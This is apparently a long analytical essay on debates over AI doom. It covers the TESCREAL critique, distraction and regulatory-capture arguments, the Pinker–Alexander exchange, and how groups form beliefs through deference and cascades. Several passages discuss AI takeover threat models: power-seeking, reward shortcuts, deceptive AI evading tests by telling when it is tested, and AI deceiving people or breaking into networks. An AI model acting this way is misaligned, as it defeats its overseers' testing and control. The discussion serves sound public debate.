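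Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on the history. Engineers test a bridge or a drug against a defined use. A system meant to do everything has no defined use, so nobody can design adequate tests for it, and Gebru and Torres conclude that building one is inherently unsafe. They want developers to build narrow systems for stated purposes. Many doomers hold a similar view. MIRI's leaders also think that tests cannot show how a very general system will behave outside them, and they want companies to stop building such systems.

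Nathalie Maréchal makes the charge in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (September 2026), which describes an "AI cult" whose members think it a moral imperative to develop AGI as fast as possible and look forward to posthumans taking over from *Homo sapiens*. Maréchal thought these ideas too silly to argue with until 2025, but changed course because the people who held them were now in power. The main example is Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX had just sold shares to the public partly on the promise of AGI. The description may fit Musk's circle, but it does not fit Yudkowsky, who thinks that developing AGI as fast as possible would get everyone killed.

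### What the bundle leaves out

James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a neuroscience researcher, criticized the TESCREAL acronym from the left in 2023, before Gebru and Torres's paper came out. They share some of Gebru and Torres's objections to the seven ideologies, and certainly their objections to the billionaires. But they think the acronym makes movements with a history of quarrelling look like a conspiracy. They say that each ideology has had a progressive wing that the critics ignore, and that condemning all seven makes it harder for the left to think about future technology. They were still making this argument in 2025 on the political podcast Bungacast, in *Are we living in fast times*.

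*Against TESCREALISM*, by the blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, argues that the bundle is guilt by association, since anyone can discredit an idea by inventing a category that includes both it and some bad things. For example, someone could smear atheists by grouping them with the godless regimes that killed millions.

That is too quick, because the seven were not picked at random. Bostrom and Yudkowsky fit most of the labels, and some of the evidence is hard to dismiss. Bostrom was among those who wrote about race and intelligence on the Extropians list, and he apologised for it in 2023. His *Superintelligence* discusses selecting embryos for intelligence, which most people would call a form of eugenics even if parents chose it freely.

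Showing that an idea descends from eugenics proves less. Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher were all eugenicists, and they developed correlation, regression and much of the statistics that researchers now use to show that an algorithm discriminates. Few people would say this discredits the research. Gebru and Torres therefore also need to show that the old prejudices survive and affect what people build. Their evidence for this is mostly quotations from prominent figures, which don't establish how many others agree.

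In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan gives the acronym more credit than most of its opponents do. Brennan compares Yudkowsky and Andreessen to a Democrat and a Republican, who seem to agree on nothing, though a medieval peasant would notice that both want to choose leaders by voting. Yudkowsky and Andreessen likewise both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will do much to decide the future and that humanity's descendants should spread to the stars. An outsider who doesn't know this will find their quarrel baffling.

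Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who accepts one of these ideas as if they accepted all of them. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI and have no interest in becoming posthuman. The LessWrong census supports this objection, since many respondents did not consider themselves effective altruists, even though rationalists and effective altruists are among the most closely related groups in the bundle.

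Brennan also thinks the philosophy matters less than Torres supposes. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone within 30 years has reason to worry about it even if they don't care about people born in a million years. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophy paper that questions the leading arguments for AI catastrophe, makes the related point that if the threat is unlikely, the case for putting it ahead of poverty or climate change weakens. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research that might be permanent. Yudkowsky supports roughly the same policy, though Torres does not share his hopes for the future.

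If the ideology drives the race, companies whose leaders do not hold it should care less about AGI. But DeepSeek, a Chinese company, has made AGI its stated goal, and money and national rivalry would be enough to explain why. The early history of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic fits Gebru and Torres's thesis better, because people from these movements helped start all three. The thesis explains how the race began in California and London more convincingly than it explains why the race continues.

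### The argument from distraction

According to the distraction argument, the public, journalists and lawmakers can attend to only a few dangers of AI at once. Extinction is the most dramatic, so it draws attention away from discrimination, surveillance, pollution and automated warfare. The companies that cause these harms then escape blame, whether or not they planned to.

Natasha Lennard (2026) made this charge in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept on 14 September, days after Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk called for AI development to slow down. Lennard declines to guess what the executives believe, but argues that talk of existential risk gives them a convenient way to avoid the harms already known. Lennard finds the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres was growing across party lines and schools were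 starting to ban AI from classrooms.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic the week before explains the timing at least as well. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, suspects that members of the movement coordinated to publicise it. They may have, but people publicise warnings when they want others to hear them. Torres is now founding an institute to argue against TESCREAL and hopes it will reach newly elected members of Congress (Torres, 2026, *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*).

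An older version of the argument is about class and race. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023), an academic account of the split between AI ethics and AI alignment, reports that ethics researchers call the alignment camp elitist. Their argument is that biased policing software or a faulty benefits system mostly hurts minorities and the poor, while rich people in technology are unlikely to suffer from AI until everyone else does. On this view, rich people in technology choose to worry about extinction because it is the only AI disaster they can picture happening to themselves.

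Some well-known figures have made remarks that support the critics. When an interviewer asked the physicist Max Tegmark about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that once everyone is extinct these other issues "cease to even matter". *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) quotes him and argues that the same priorities now govern research and corporate policy. Most of the safety frameworks that leading AI companies publish set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but few set any for racial discrimination. Nvidia's and Cohere's frameworks do address discrimination.

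Silva and Oduro used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total to 6.4% and overtook ethics papers. Of the ethics papers, 78% mentioned some direct harm to society, compared with 11% of the safety papers. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

The contrast between 11% and 78% partly reflects how the papers were sorted. The models had to put each paper in one category, and "ethics" was defined as research on harms that AI causes to people and groups, so a paper about such harms would usually have been put there. Safety research did grow, from roughly 35 papers a year to about 1,300. But the conferences nearly tripled in size, so ethics research could have shrunk as a share while growing in number. To show that interest in catastrophe was a distraction, someone would have to find that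 it caused work on present harms to shrink, or to grow more slowly than it otherwise would have.

The argument also implies that people who hear about extinction will care less about bias or job losses, but survey experiments have so far not supported this. Gebru's own complaint is about money and jobs, which are more limited than public concern. She told Truthdig's audience that she could once ignore the people who worried about superintelligence, but that they now controlled so much of the funding that they were preventing her from doing her work.

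### Hype, and rules that shut out rivals

Two business motives could lead a company to warn about its own product. One is advertising, since an AI capable of exterminating humanity could presumably also do routine office work, which would attract investors. The other is regulatory capture, since the warnings could lead to rules that the company can afford to follow and its competitors can't.

The second motive arises because a fixed cost burdens small companies more than large ones. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $10 million a year. That adds 0.1% to the costs of a company that spends $10 billion a year, and 50% to those of a start-up that spends $20 million. The large company might well support such a law even if the law did nothing for safety.

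Andreessen made this argument famous in June 2023 with his essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He borrowed a distinction that economists draw from Prohibition. Baptists supported the alcohol ban because they thought drinking was wicked, and bootleggers because they made money selling illegal liquor. In Andreessen's account, the AI doomers are the Baptists, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want the government to protect a small cartel of AI companies from start-ups and free software. He thinks the bootleggers, unlike the Baptists, usually get what they want.

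David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, applied the idea to one company. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", a charge that is part of the administration's wider quarrel with effective altruists. Axios reported that he used the term "regulatory capture" again about the legislation that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in November 2026. Andreessen and Sacks have interests of their own, since both made careers of investing in the kind of company that new rules might burden. Neither their investments nor Amodei's shares show that either side is wrong.

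The theory of regulatory capture predicts that the largest companies will support safety laws, particularly laws that are hard on small firms. Their record in California is mixed. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety precautions for models that cost over $100 million to train. Few start-ups could afford to train such a model, so the bill would have given incumbents little advantage over them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, Anthropic gave it lukewarm support after amendments, and the governor vetoed it. The following year Anthropic endorsed a milder law, SB 53, which places its heaviest duties on developers with revenues above $500 million. The theory fits the industry as a whole poorly, but it could still be true of Anthropic, which already did much of what SB 53 requires and so had less to lose from it than its biggest rivals.

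### "AI Safety Is Not a Corporate Plot"

Scott Alexander thinks hype, distraction and capture are all plainly false explanations of why companies warn about AI. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives three reasons. Experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside. The company leaders now giving these warnings gave them before they had companies. And if the warnings were a plot, it would be an incredibly stupid one.

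To support the first reason, he cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or cause its "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

Grace's group, AI Impacts, developed alongside MIRI and has taken money from Open Philanthropy, so it is hardly a neutral pollster. Its previous survey, in 2023, shows how estimates of AI risk can change with the wording of the question. The group invited everyone it could reach who had recently published at six leading venues, and 2,778 people answered, about 15% of those invited. It told them little about the contents beforehand so that the replies would not come only from people worried about AI. The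 median researcher gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Another set of respondents was asked about the same outcome resulting from human inability to control AI, and their median was 10%, even though this narrower possibility cannot be more likely. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%.

People who rate the narrower event as more likely than the broader one have probably not thought hard about either, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The low response rate matters less for Alexander's purpose than it seems. Even if every researcher who ignored the 2023 survey thought the risk was below 10%, the respondents who put it at 10% or more would still make up 6% to 8% of everyone invited. Company marketing could hardly account for so many worried researchers. The figures Alexander quotes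 don't establish that outsiders are just as concerned as company staff, because that would require asking both groups the same question and comparing their answers.

Alexander also points to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning and began warning the public in 2023. He says that neither was affiliated with a major AI company. That is true of Bengio, but Hinton had worked at Google for a decade and left that year so that he could speak freely. The third winner, Yann LeCun, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried, though he would have a business reason to talk about extinction if it were good advertising.

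Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he thought this might cost him $2 million in shares. Someone who exaggerated the danger of AI to raise the value of those shares would normally try to keep them.

Alexander's second reason rests mainly on Amodei. In October 2013, before OpenAI existed and before he worked in technology, Amodei took part in a long recorded discussion with Yudkowsky about the risk from superintelligence. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped to get rival AI organisations to cooperate on safety. He hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed a coalition of laboratories to avoid an arms race. Hedley later told The New Yorker that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how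 the company could raise more money and win.

Gebru, a critic of Amodei, unintentionally supports this part of the case. She recalls that many people in the field laughed at Musk about a decade ago when he compared AI to summoning the devil. At that time, warning about superintelligence was more likely to damage a researcher's reputation than to make anyone rich.

Share prices offer the easiest test of the claim that the plot would be stupid. Lennard, who suggests the warnings may be hype to draw investment, concedes that AI stocks fell during the September alarm. A company that tells the public its product may kill them also risks putting off customers and invites lawmakers to ban the product. Hype could still work if an executive described a distant danger in terms that made the product sound powerful and asked for no particular action. A call to slow the whole industry down does not fit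 that description well.

### When a sincere belief pays

All this is good evidence that the people giving warnings mean them, but sincere warnings could still serve an ideology or a business interest. In Andreessen's analogy, the Baptists were sincere and the bootleggers still profited from their campaign. Lennard's version of the distraction argument doesn't require anyone to lie either.

A belief can also serve the person who holds it. In the 2010s, some people who feared AI concluded that nobody should build it. Others concluded that somebody would build it regardless, so it was better for careful people to do it. Both groups were sincere, but investors could fund only the second. As a result, nearly all the heads of AI companies who worry about extinction hold the second view. Nobody had to change their mind to get the money, because investors funded people who already held that view.

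Some of the sharpest criticism of this kind comes from people who share the fear of AI doom. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, follows eight people who worked together at OpenAI, most of them directly on scaling up or releasing the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, and who later founded, led or advised Anthropic. It argues that they sped up the AI race and that none of their safety research was important enough to justify doing so. If that is right, years of sincere worry about AI led them to help bring about what they feared, and several of them became rich as a result.

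Amodei's 2013 conversation cannot rebut this criticism, because it shows only that he was worried before he had anything to sell. Better evidence would be a decision that clearly put safety ahead of the company's interest, such as holding back a profitable model while rivals released theirs. Coxon and Kokotajlo put safety ahead of their own shares, and both had to leave their jobs to do it.

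## The defence, and Steven Pinker's exchange with Scott Alexander

The sincerity of people like Coxon and Kokotajlo doesn't settle whether AI is as dangerous as they think. In the autumn of 2026 the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker argued about that danger with the writer Scott Alexander. Pinker has publicly doubted AI catastrophe for more than a decade, most fully in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). The two agree about most other things. Pinker calls himself a rationalist and supports effective altruism, though he says he means the original, lower-case versions of both.

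### A challenge and three long letters

On 20 September Alexander, annoyed by some of Pinker's social media posts, challenged him on X to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He wrote that debates with an audience vote reduce a complex issue to two sides and reward put-downs. Alexander likes bets as a test of belief, and Pinker suggested that people bet on verifiable predictions instead of on which speaker a crowd will prefer. He then set out four arguments he had made against AI doom.

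Alexander replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). He agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth, though he had proposed one. He addressed the four arguments in order and then attacked Pinker's conduct.

Pinker's second letter, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), came out on 23 November. It begins with the grimmer ending of "AI 2027", a forecast Alexander co-wrote. In that ending, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. Four days after the letter came out, Pinker repeated his doubts in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up* (2026), an episode of a podcast hosted by Michael Shermer, the founder of Skeptic magazine. Alexander does not appear to have replied since.

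### What intelligence is

Pinker thinks doomers imagine intelligence as a quantity of power, on a line that runs from animals through dull people and clever people to AI, and then to a superintelligence that knows everything. He thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. It also needs knowledge of the world, which it can get only by observation and experiment. However clever an AI is, it can't deduce from first principles whether a new drug will damage people's livers after five years.

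Alexander replies that he needs only a common-sense notion of intelligence, by which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the series will surpass humans. He accepts that progress will eventually level off, but sees no good argument that it will do so just below the human level.

Alexander also reviews Pinker's past predictions. In 2022 the two men debated at length by email whether larger language models would be more capable. Aaronson, in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, recalls that Pinker's side was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. For example, the models of the time could not reliably say how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then added another. Alexander expected larger models to get this right and Pinker guessed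 that they wouldn't, but GPT-4 did. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that AI could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that it would improve exponentially. As an example of what has happened since, Alexander cites an internal OpenAI model that solved Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow.

Pinker underestimated how fast AI would improve. His point about experiments holds up better, because mathematics is one of the few fields that can advance without them. A system that can settle the Navier–Stokes problem by reasoning alone might still have to wait years for the results of a clinical trial.

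Alexander then draws on psychology, Pinker's own field. Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and they call the common factor *g*. Researchers have since found something like it in rats and across species of primates. Alexander sees the same pattern in AI, since the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts. But each generation of models has had more computing power, more data and better training than the last, so unrelated skills would have improved together even without a general factor, just as cameras and batteries have in phones.

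Alexander's case doesn't depend on *g*, and some of what he has written elsewhere is close to Pinker's picture of a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), he says that AI can already answer questions in quantum physics, which take more intelligence than most office jobs, but that it remains confused, poor at acting on its own and prone to making things up. He expects these gaps to close.

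Even if they do, someone could doubt how much power the extra intelligence would bring. *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence* is an email exchange between Pinker and the political writer Hanania, published by Hanania, that grew out of Hanania's argument that intelligence has diminishing returns. That argument works best against a single godlike mind. A million copies of a competent engineer, each working a hundred times faster than a person, could each do a century's thinking in a year without any new kind of intelligence. They would still have to wait for experiments, but they wouldn't need new science to break into computer networks or deceive people.

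### Why a machine would want power

Pinker separates intelligence from motives. In *Enlightenment Now* he defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and argues that this ability doesn't supply the goal itself. He says humans are both clever and domineering because they evolved by competing with one another, whereas AI is designed by engineers. During the 2022 debate he mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination".

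Doomers accept Pinker's premise that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any goal, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. It is one of their main reasons for worry, because it implies that a very clever system need not have decent goals. They expect AI to seek power because power helps with almost any aim, not because AI will enjoy domination. They call this argument instrumental convergence. Commenters on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* were dismayed that Pinker, whose books they loved, had argued about AI for years without addressing this.

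Pinker's stronger objection is to the thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns human bodies into raw material, a scenario he still calls preposterous. In *Enlightenment Now* he asked how a system could be brilliant enough to rearrange matter at will yet too stupid to see that its makers did not want to become paperclips. This is a good reply to a story about an AI that takes its orders too literally, but it does not address the worry that an AI could understand what its makers want and still have acquired some other aim in training.

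Alexander's worry is of the second kind. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire that summarises both men's cases, Robbins (2026) has Alexander argue that a machine can end up with goals its builders never intended, because it generalises wrongly or finds shortcuts to its rewards. If so, the matter depends on how reliably training gives a system the aims its makers want, not on how intelligence is defined. Researchers can study that reliability in existing systems.

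By Robbins's account, Pinker also thinks that AI's dependence on people for chips and electricity is a safeguard against an apocalypse, while Alexander expects people to hand control to the machines voluntarily. The safeguard works only while people are able and willing to cut off the supply. A hospital or an army that relied on AI for its daily work would find that very hard, even if it suspected something was wrong.

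### "Moods with decimal points"

Alexander has given different figures for the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Pinker quotes him at one in five and at one in three, and Robbins reports 25% to 30%. The highest figure comes from a 2023 essay explaining why he was less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. Much of his hope rested on a middle period in which AI would be capable enough to help with alignment research but not yet to take over. His estimate therefore depends on how long that period lasts and whether people use it well. He is more precise about dates. He defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

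Pinker dismisses such estimates of doom as "moods with decimal points". He had explained part of his objection three years earlier, in remarks that appeared in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). He accused people who fear AI of a "bad epistemic habit" that they share with parts of the rationalist and EA communities. In his view, they start with a couple of assumptions and build a long chain of abstract reasoning on them, adding more dubious assumptions along the way.

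Long chains of argument do deserve suspicion, because ten independent steps that are each 90% likely have only about a 35% chance of all being true. Some people who fear AI have done this arithmetic themselves. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, divided the case for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

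| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| People become able to build AI that plans and acts strategically | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% |
| The damage grows until humans permanently lose control | 40% |
| Losing control is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

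The product of these is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his total to more than 10%. The method makes his reasons easy to inspect, but small changes to the estimates for each step greatly change the total. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five steps raises it to 12%, and subtracting ten cuts it to 2%. Nobody can tell by introspection whether a step is 40% or 50% likely, so Pinker is largely right on this point. The leaders who met in early 2026 gave estimates from 5% to 95% despite having access to much the same evidence, which also supports him.

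But a probability can be vague without being low. A government deciding whether to delay a powerful new model has to act on some view of the risk, even if no official writes a number down. All of Carlsmith's totals, including the 2%, would justify spending a great deal on safety. The weakness of other people's estimates doesn't show that the danger deserves little attention. To show that, Pinker would have to give reasons to think its probability is much lower than 2%.

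Another complaint is that no observation could prove the doomers wrong. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say that the AI safety community has no standard argument for critics to answer and no single text that unifies it. The three run Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader objected to their insistence on empirical evidence and added that Yudkowsky had, unsurprisingly, anticipated it in the Sequences, which is a weak reply to critics who suspect the community of deferring to its founder.

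The complaint has some force against stories in which a dangerous AI behaves perfectly until it is ready to strike, because good behaviour then fits both a safe system and a dangerous one. But if the deception were imperfect, a clean record would offer some reassurance. A dangerous AI that passed any single test 95% of the time would pass twenty independent tests in a row only 36% of the time. A clean record would offer no reassurance if the AI could always tell when it was being tested.

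### Whether the alarm does more harm than good

Pinker thinks AI poses dangers. His first letter appeared under the line that these dangers are real but "doomerism may be counterproductive", and his second distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. In *Enlightenment Now* he argued that people have a limited supply of money, brainpower and anxiety, and that those who constantly hear about the end of the world may give up on problems they could solve.

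In *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, a reply to the book, Freitas-Groff (2018) shared the concern about resources but said that it begs the question, because people should spend money on AI risk if and only if the risk is serious. Whether the anxiety is worth it also depends on whether the danger is real. Pinker's claim that alarm makes people give up is different, because it could be true even if the danger were real. Anyone can check it by looking at what frightened people do.

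Pinker and Alexander are closer on policy than their tone suggests, though not as close as Robbins makes them sound. She concludes that both think AI is dangerous and should be regulated but not banned. In her account, Pinker favours safeguards such as legal liability for harm and an industry body with state backing, while Alexander wants limits on computing power. But she also reports that Alexander thinks the alternative, if alignment research fails, is a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, notes that Alexander also supports campaigning for a global pause. Alexander opposes a strategy known as SURA, "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", in which people at AI companies would stop work whether or not their rivals did. Mowshowitz, who thinks people building something that might kill everyone should usually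 stop, found much of Alexander's reasoning poor by Alexander's own standards.

Pinker and Alexander disagree most about whether machines might suffer, which is a separate question from whether AI will kill anyone. Pinker calls concern for machine suffering "depraved". Robbins reports that Alexander cites a "pain vector", a pattern inside a model that researchers associate with pain, and compares sceptics to the surgeons who once operated on infants without anaesthetic.

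### Arguing about people

Alexander was angriest that critics, in his view, talk about the people who fear AI instead of their reasons. He accused Pinker of saying, or helping others to say, that these people are afraid only because they are male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy, that they are paranoid and that everyone should laugh them out of the room. Pinker replied that he had never criticised Alexander or called him names, and that calling an idea preposterous does not insult the person who holds it.

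Pinker has nevertheless done some of what Alexander describes. In a 2015 essay for the website Edge, he found it telling that so many "techno-prophets" could not imagine AI developing along female lines, able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate anyone. His 2023 remarks discussed the community's overlapping membership as well as its arguments. Alexander also got personal, calling Pinker's writing on AI "dishonorable" and admitting that he would enjoy watching Pinker squirm on a stage.

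The community's general defence is that a belief's origin does not settle whether it is true. Logicians call the opposite assumption the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake with its tail in its mouth, but chemists accept the structure because experiments support it. AI might likewise be dangerous even if everyone who first said so was lonely, male and fond of science fiction, though Alexander grants that many debates about AI itself are hard to resolve. Yudkowsky set out the underlying rule in a 2007 essay called "Argument Screens Off Authority". Once you have examined someone's reasons in full, neither their credentials nor their failings should make much further difference to you.

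The rule helps only people who can examine the reasons in full. Most legislators and members of the public can't, so they have to decide whom to trust, and for them the origin of a belief is evidence. Suppose a senator puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and then learns that a group of clever people believes in the danger. If such a group was four times as likely to form this belief if it were true as if it were false, the senator should move to 4 to 19, or about 17%. If the group would have believed it either way, the senator should stay at 5%. A convincing explanation of the belief in terms of religion or money can therefore remove a reason to believe in the danger, but it can't take the senator below 5%. Both the critics who treat such explanations as disproof and the defenders who treat them as irrelevant have gone too far.

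In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested that a novice choosing between rival experts look at how well each side answers the other, how many other experts agree with each side, and the rivals' credentials, track records, and any interests or biases that might sway them. He warned that agreement adds nothing if a guru's followers would repeat whatever the guru said. An outsider therefore needs to know whether people who fear AI reached their views separately or took them from Yudkowsky and a few others, and whether they gave knowledgeable critics a proper hearing.

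Assessing Pinker's claim that doomerism is counterproductive requires other evidence about how the fear affects people who have it and whether public alarm exceeds the danger. How much influence the community has over governments also matters, because officials who hear only its advisers can't compare experts. Of these, past predictions are the easiest for an outsider to check, at least where forecasters gave dates. Alexander has already held Pinker to his predictions, and by 2026 Alexander's own side had also published many that could be checked.

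## Whether members defer too much to prominent figures

Goldman warned that a guru's followers add no evidence when they repeat what the guru told them. But people can also settle on a false belief without a guru, even if each of them reasons well. In the early 1990s, economists described how this happens, and their model gives a precise meaning to the charge that rationalists get their beliefs about AI from one another.

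### The third person in the queue

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, imagined people deciding in turn whether to adopt a new behaviour. The model works the same way for beliefs. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and people take turns announcing whether they accept it. Each person has one private piece of evidence, which points to the correct answer 70% of the time. Everyone hears the earlier announcements but not the evidence behind them.

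*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) calls the first three people Ann, Bob and Carol. Ann has only her own evidence, so she follows it. Bob can infer her evidence from her announcement. He announces the same thing if his own evidence agrees, and tosses a coin if it disagrees, because the two pieces cancel out. Carol hears both announcements. When the claim is true, the chances are as follows.

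| Ann and Bob | Chance | What Carol does |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept the claim | 59.5% | Accepts it, whatever her own evidence |
| Both reject it | 19.5% | Rejects it, whatever her own evidence |
| They disagree | 21% | Follows her own evidence, as Ann did |

If Ann and Bob both accept the claim, Carol should be about 75% sure of it before looking at her own evidence, because they are about three times as likely to both accept it if it is true as if it is false. If her evidence points the other way, she drops to 57%, which is still more than half, so she accepts the claim anyway. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from her announcement and is in the same position as she was, as is everyone who follows. A thousand people may end up agreeing, but their agreement is no stronger evidence for the claim than Ann's and Bob's alone.

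If Ann and Bob disagree, the process starts again with Carol. Over all the rounds, the chance that everyone ends up wrong is

0.195 ÷ (1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.247,

or about a quarter. If people showed each other their evidence and went with the majority, a group of 11 would be wrong about 8% of the time and a group of 21 less than 3%. Larger groups would do better still, whereas the cascade is wrong a quarter of the time however many people join it.

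Cascades are also easy to break, because they rest on little evidence. In this example, publishing one further piece of contrary evidence would be enough to make people consult their own evidence again. Until that happens, a cascade can do serious harm. The 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues cites research on patients awaiting transplants who turned down good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had done so.

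The model fits the rationalists only in part, because they publish their reasons, often at great length, and people in the model eventually reach the truth when they can see each other's evidence. Someone may well be in a cascade if they hear at a party that most of the guests have a p(doom) above 20% and raise their own to match, but not if they work through the argument for catastrophe and find it convincing.

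A cascade should also make people agree, but the leaders who met in early 2026 disagreed widely about the size of the risk. If they are in a cascade, it concerns the more basic belief that the danger is serious.

### Copies, departures and close networks

A listener cannot easily tell how much evidence is behind a group's shared view. Suppose ten people once put the chance of catastrophe at 11%, or odds of 1 to 8, and all ten now put it at 20%, or 1 to 4. If each of them found a separate piece of evidence that doubled the odds, combining all ten pieces would give odds of 128 to 1, or more than 99%. If eight of them copied the other two, there are only two pieces of evidence, and combining them gives odds of 1 to 2, or 33%. In both cases, the listener hears the same estimate from all ten people. The two who found the evidence can also be misled if they take the other eight's agreement as confirmation.

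A group's average opinion can also become more extreme without anyone changing their mind. Yudkowsky called this evaporative cooling, after the way a liquid cools as its fastest molecules escape. Suppose five people in a group of ten put the risk at 10% and the other five put it at 50%. If three of the less worried people leave, the group's average rises from 30% to 39%. Kelly's research undermined Yudkowsky's example, a flying saucer group, but the arithmetic applies to any group whose moderates leave first. New members can have the opposite effect. Many people have joined AI safety since 2022, and if they were less worried than existing members, they would have lowered the average.

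Close contact can also lead a group to settle on the wrong answer. The philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated groups of scientists choosing between two treatments. Each scientist tests whichever treatment looks better so far and shares the results with the colleagues they are connected to. Groups with fewer connections took longer to agree but were right more often. If everyone is connected to everyone else, unlucky early results can lead the whole group to drop the better treatment, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. With fewer connections, those results spread more slowly, so somebody is likely to keep testing the better treatment for long enough to find out that it is better.

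Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later found that this advantage mostly disappears unless the problem is hard, for example because the two treatments are almost equally good. AI alignment is surely a hard problem, and people who share houses and offices in Berkeley hear each other's opinions quickly. If a few respected researchers declare an approach hopeless, newcomers might never try it. It would be hard to know how often this has happened, because nobody would have done the research that could show they were wrong.

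### Yudkowsky's early predictions

The best-known case against deferring to Yudkowsky came from within the community, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022). Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, wrote it shortly after Yudkowsky published an essay saying humanity was almost certain to die and could only hope to "die with dignity". Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage. He thought many people were more frightened than they needed to be, and that newcomers in particular were giving too much weight to Yudkowsky's opinion, either directly or because people around them did.

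Garfinkel began with Yudkowsky's clearest failures. In 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he guessed that advanced nanotechnology, which builds things atom by atom, would arrive "no later than 2010" and would probably destroy humanity. As Garfinkel understands it, this was a large part of the reason for founding the Singularity Institute, which at first meant to build a friendly superintelligence before anyone could misuse nanotechnology. In 2001 Yudkowsky apparently expected his small team's AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010. The institute was also sponsoring a new programming language called Flare, which, according to its documentation, would solve problems no other language realistically could.

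The next example is Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Robin Hanson about how AI would develop. Yudkowsky imagined "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team with a few deep insights would write an AI that needed little computing power. The AI would then rewrite its own code until it was far more capable than people. Hanson thought Yudkowsky underrated computing power and accumulated knowledge. The AI systems built since have needed enormous computing power and data, which Garfinkel counts in Hanson's favour. He also notes that Hanson praised Cyc, a project to type common sense into a computer by hand, which now looks like a dead end.

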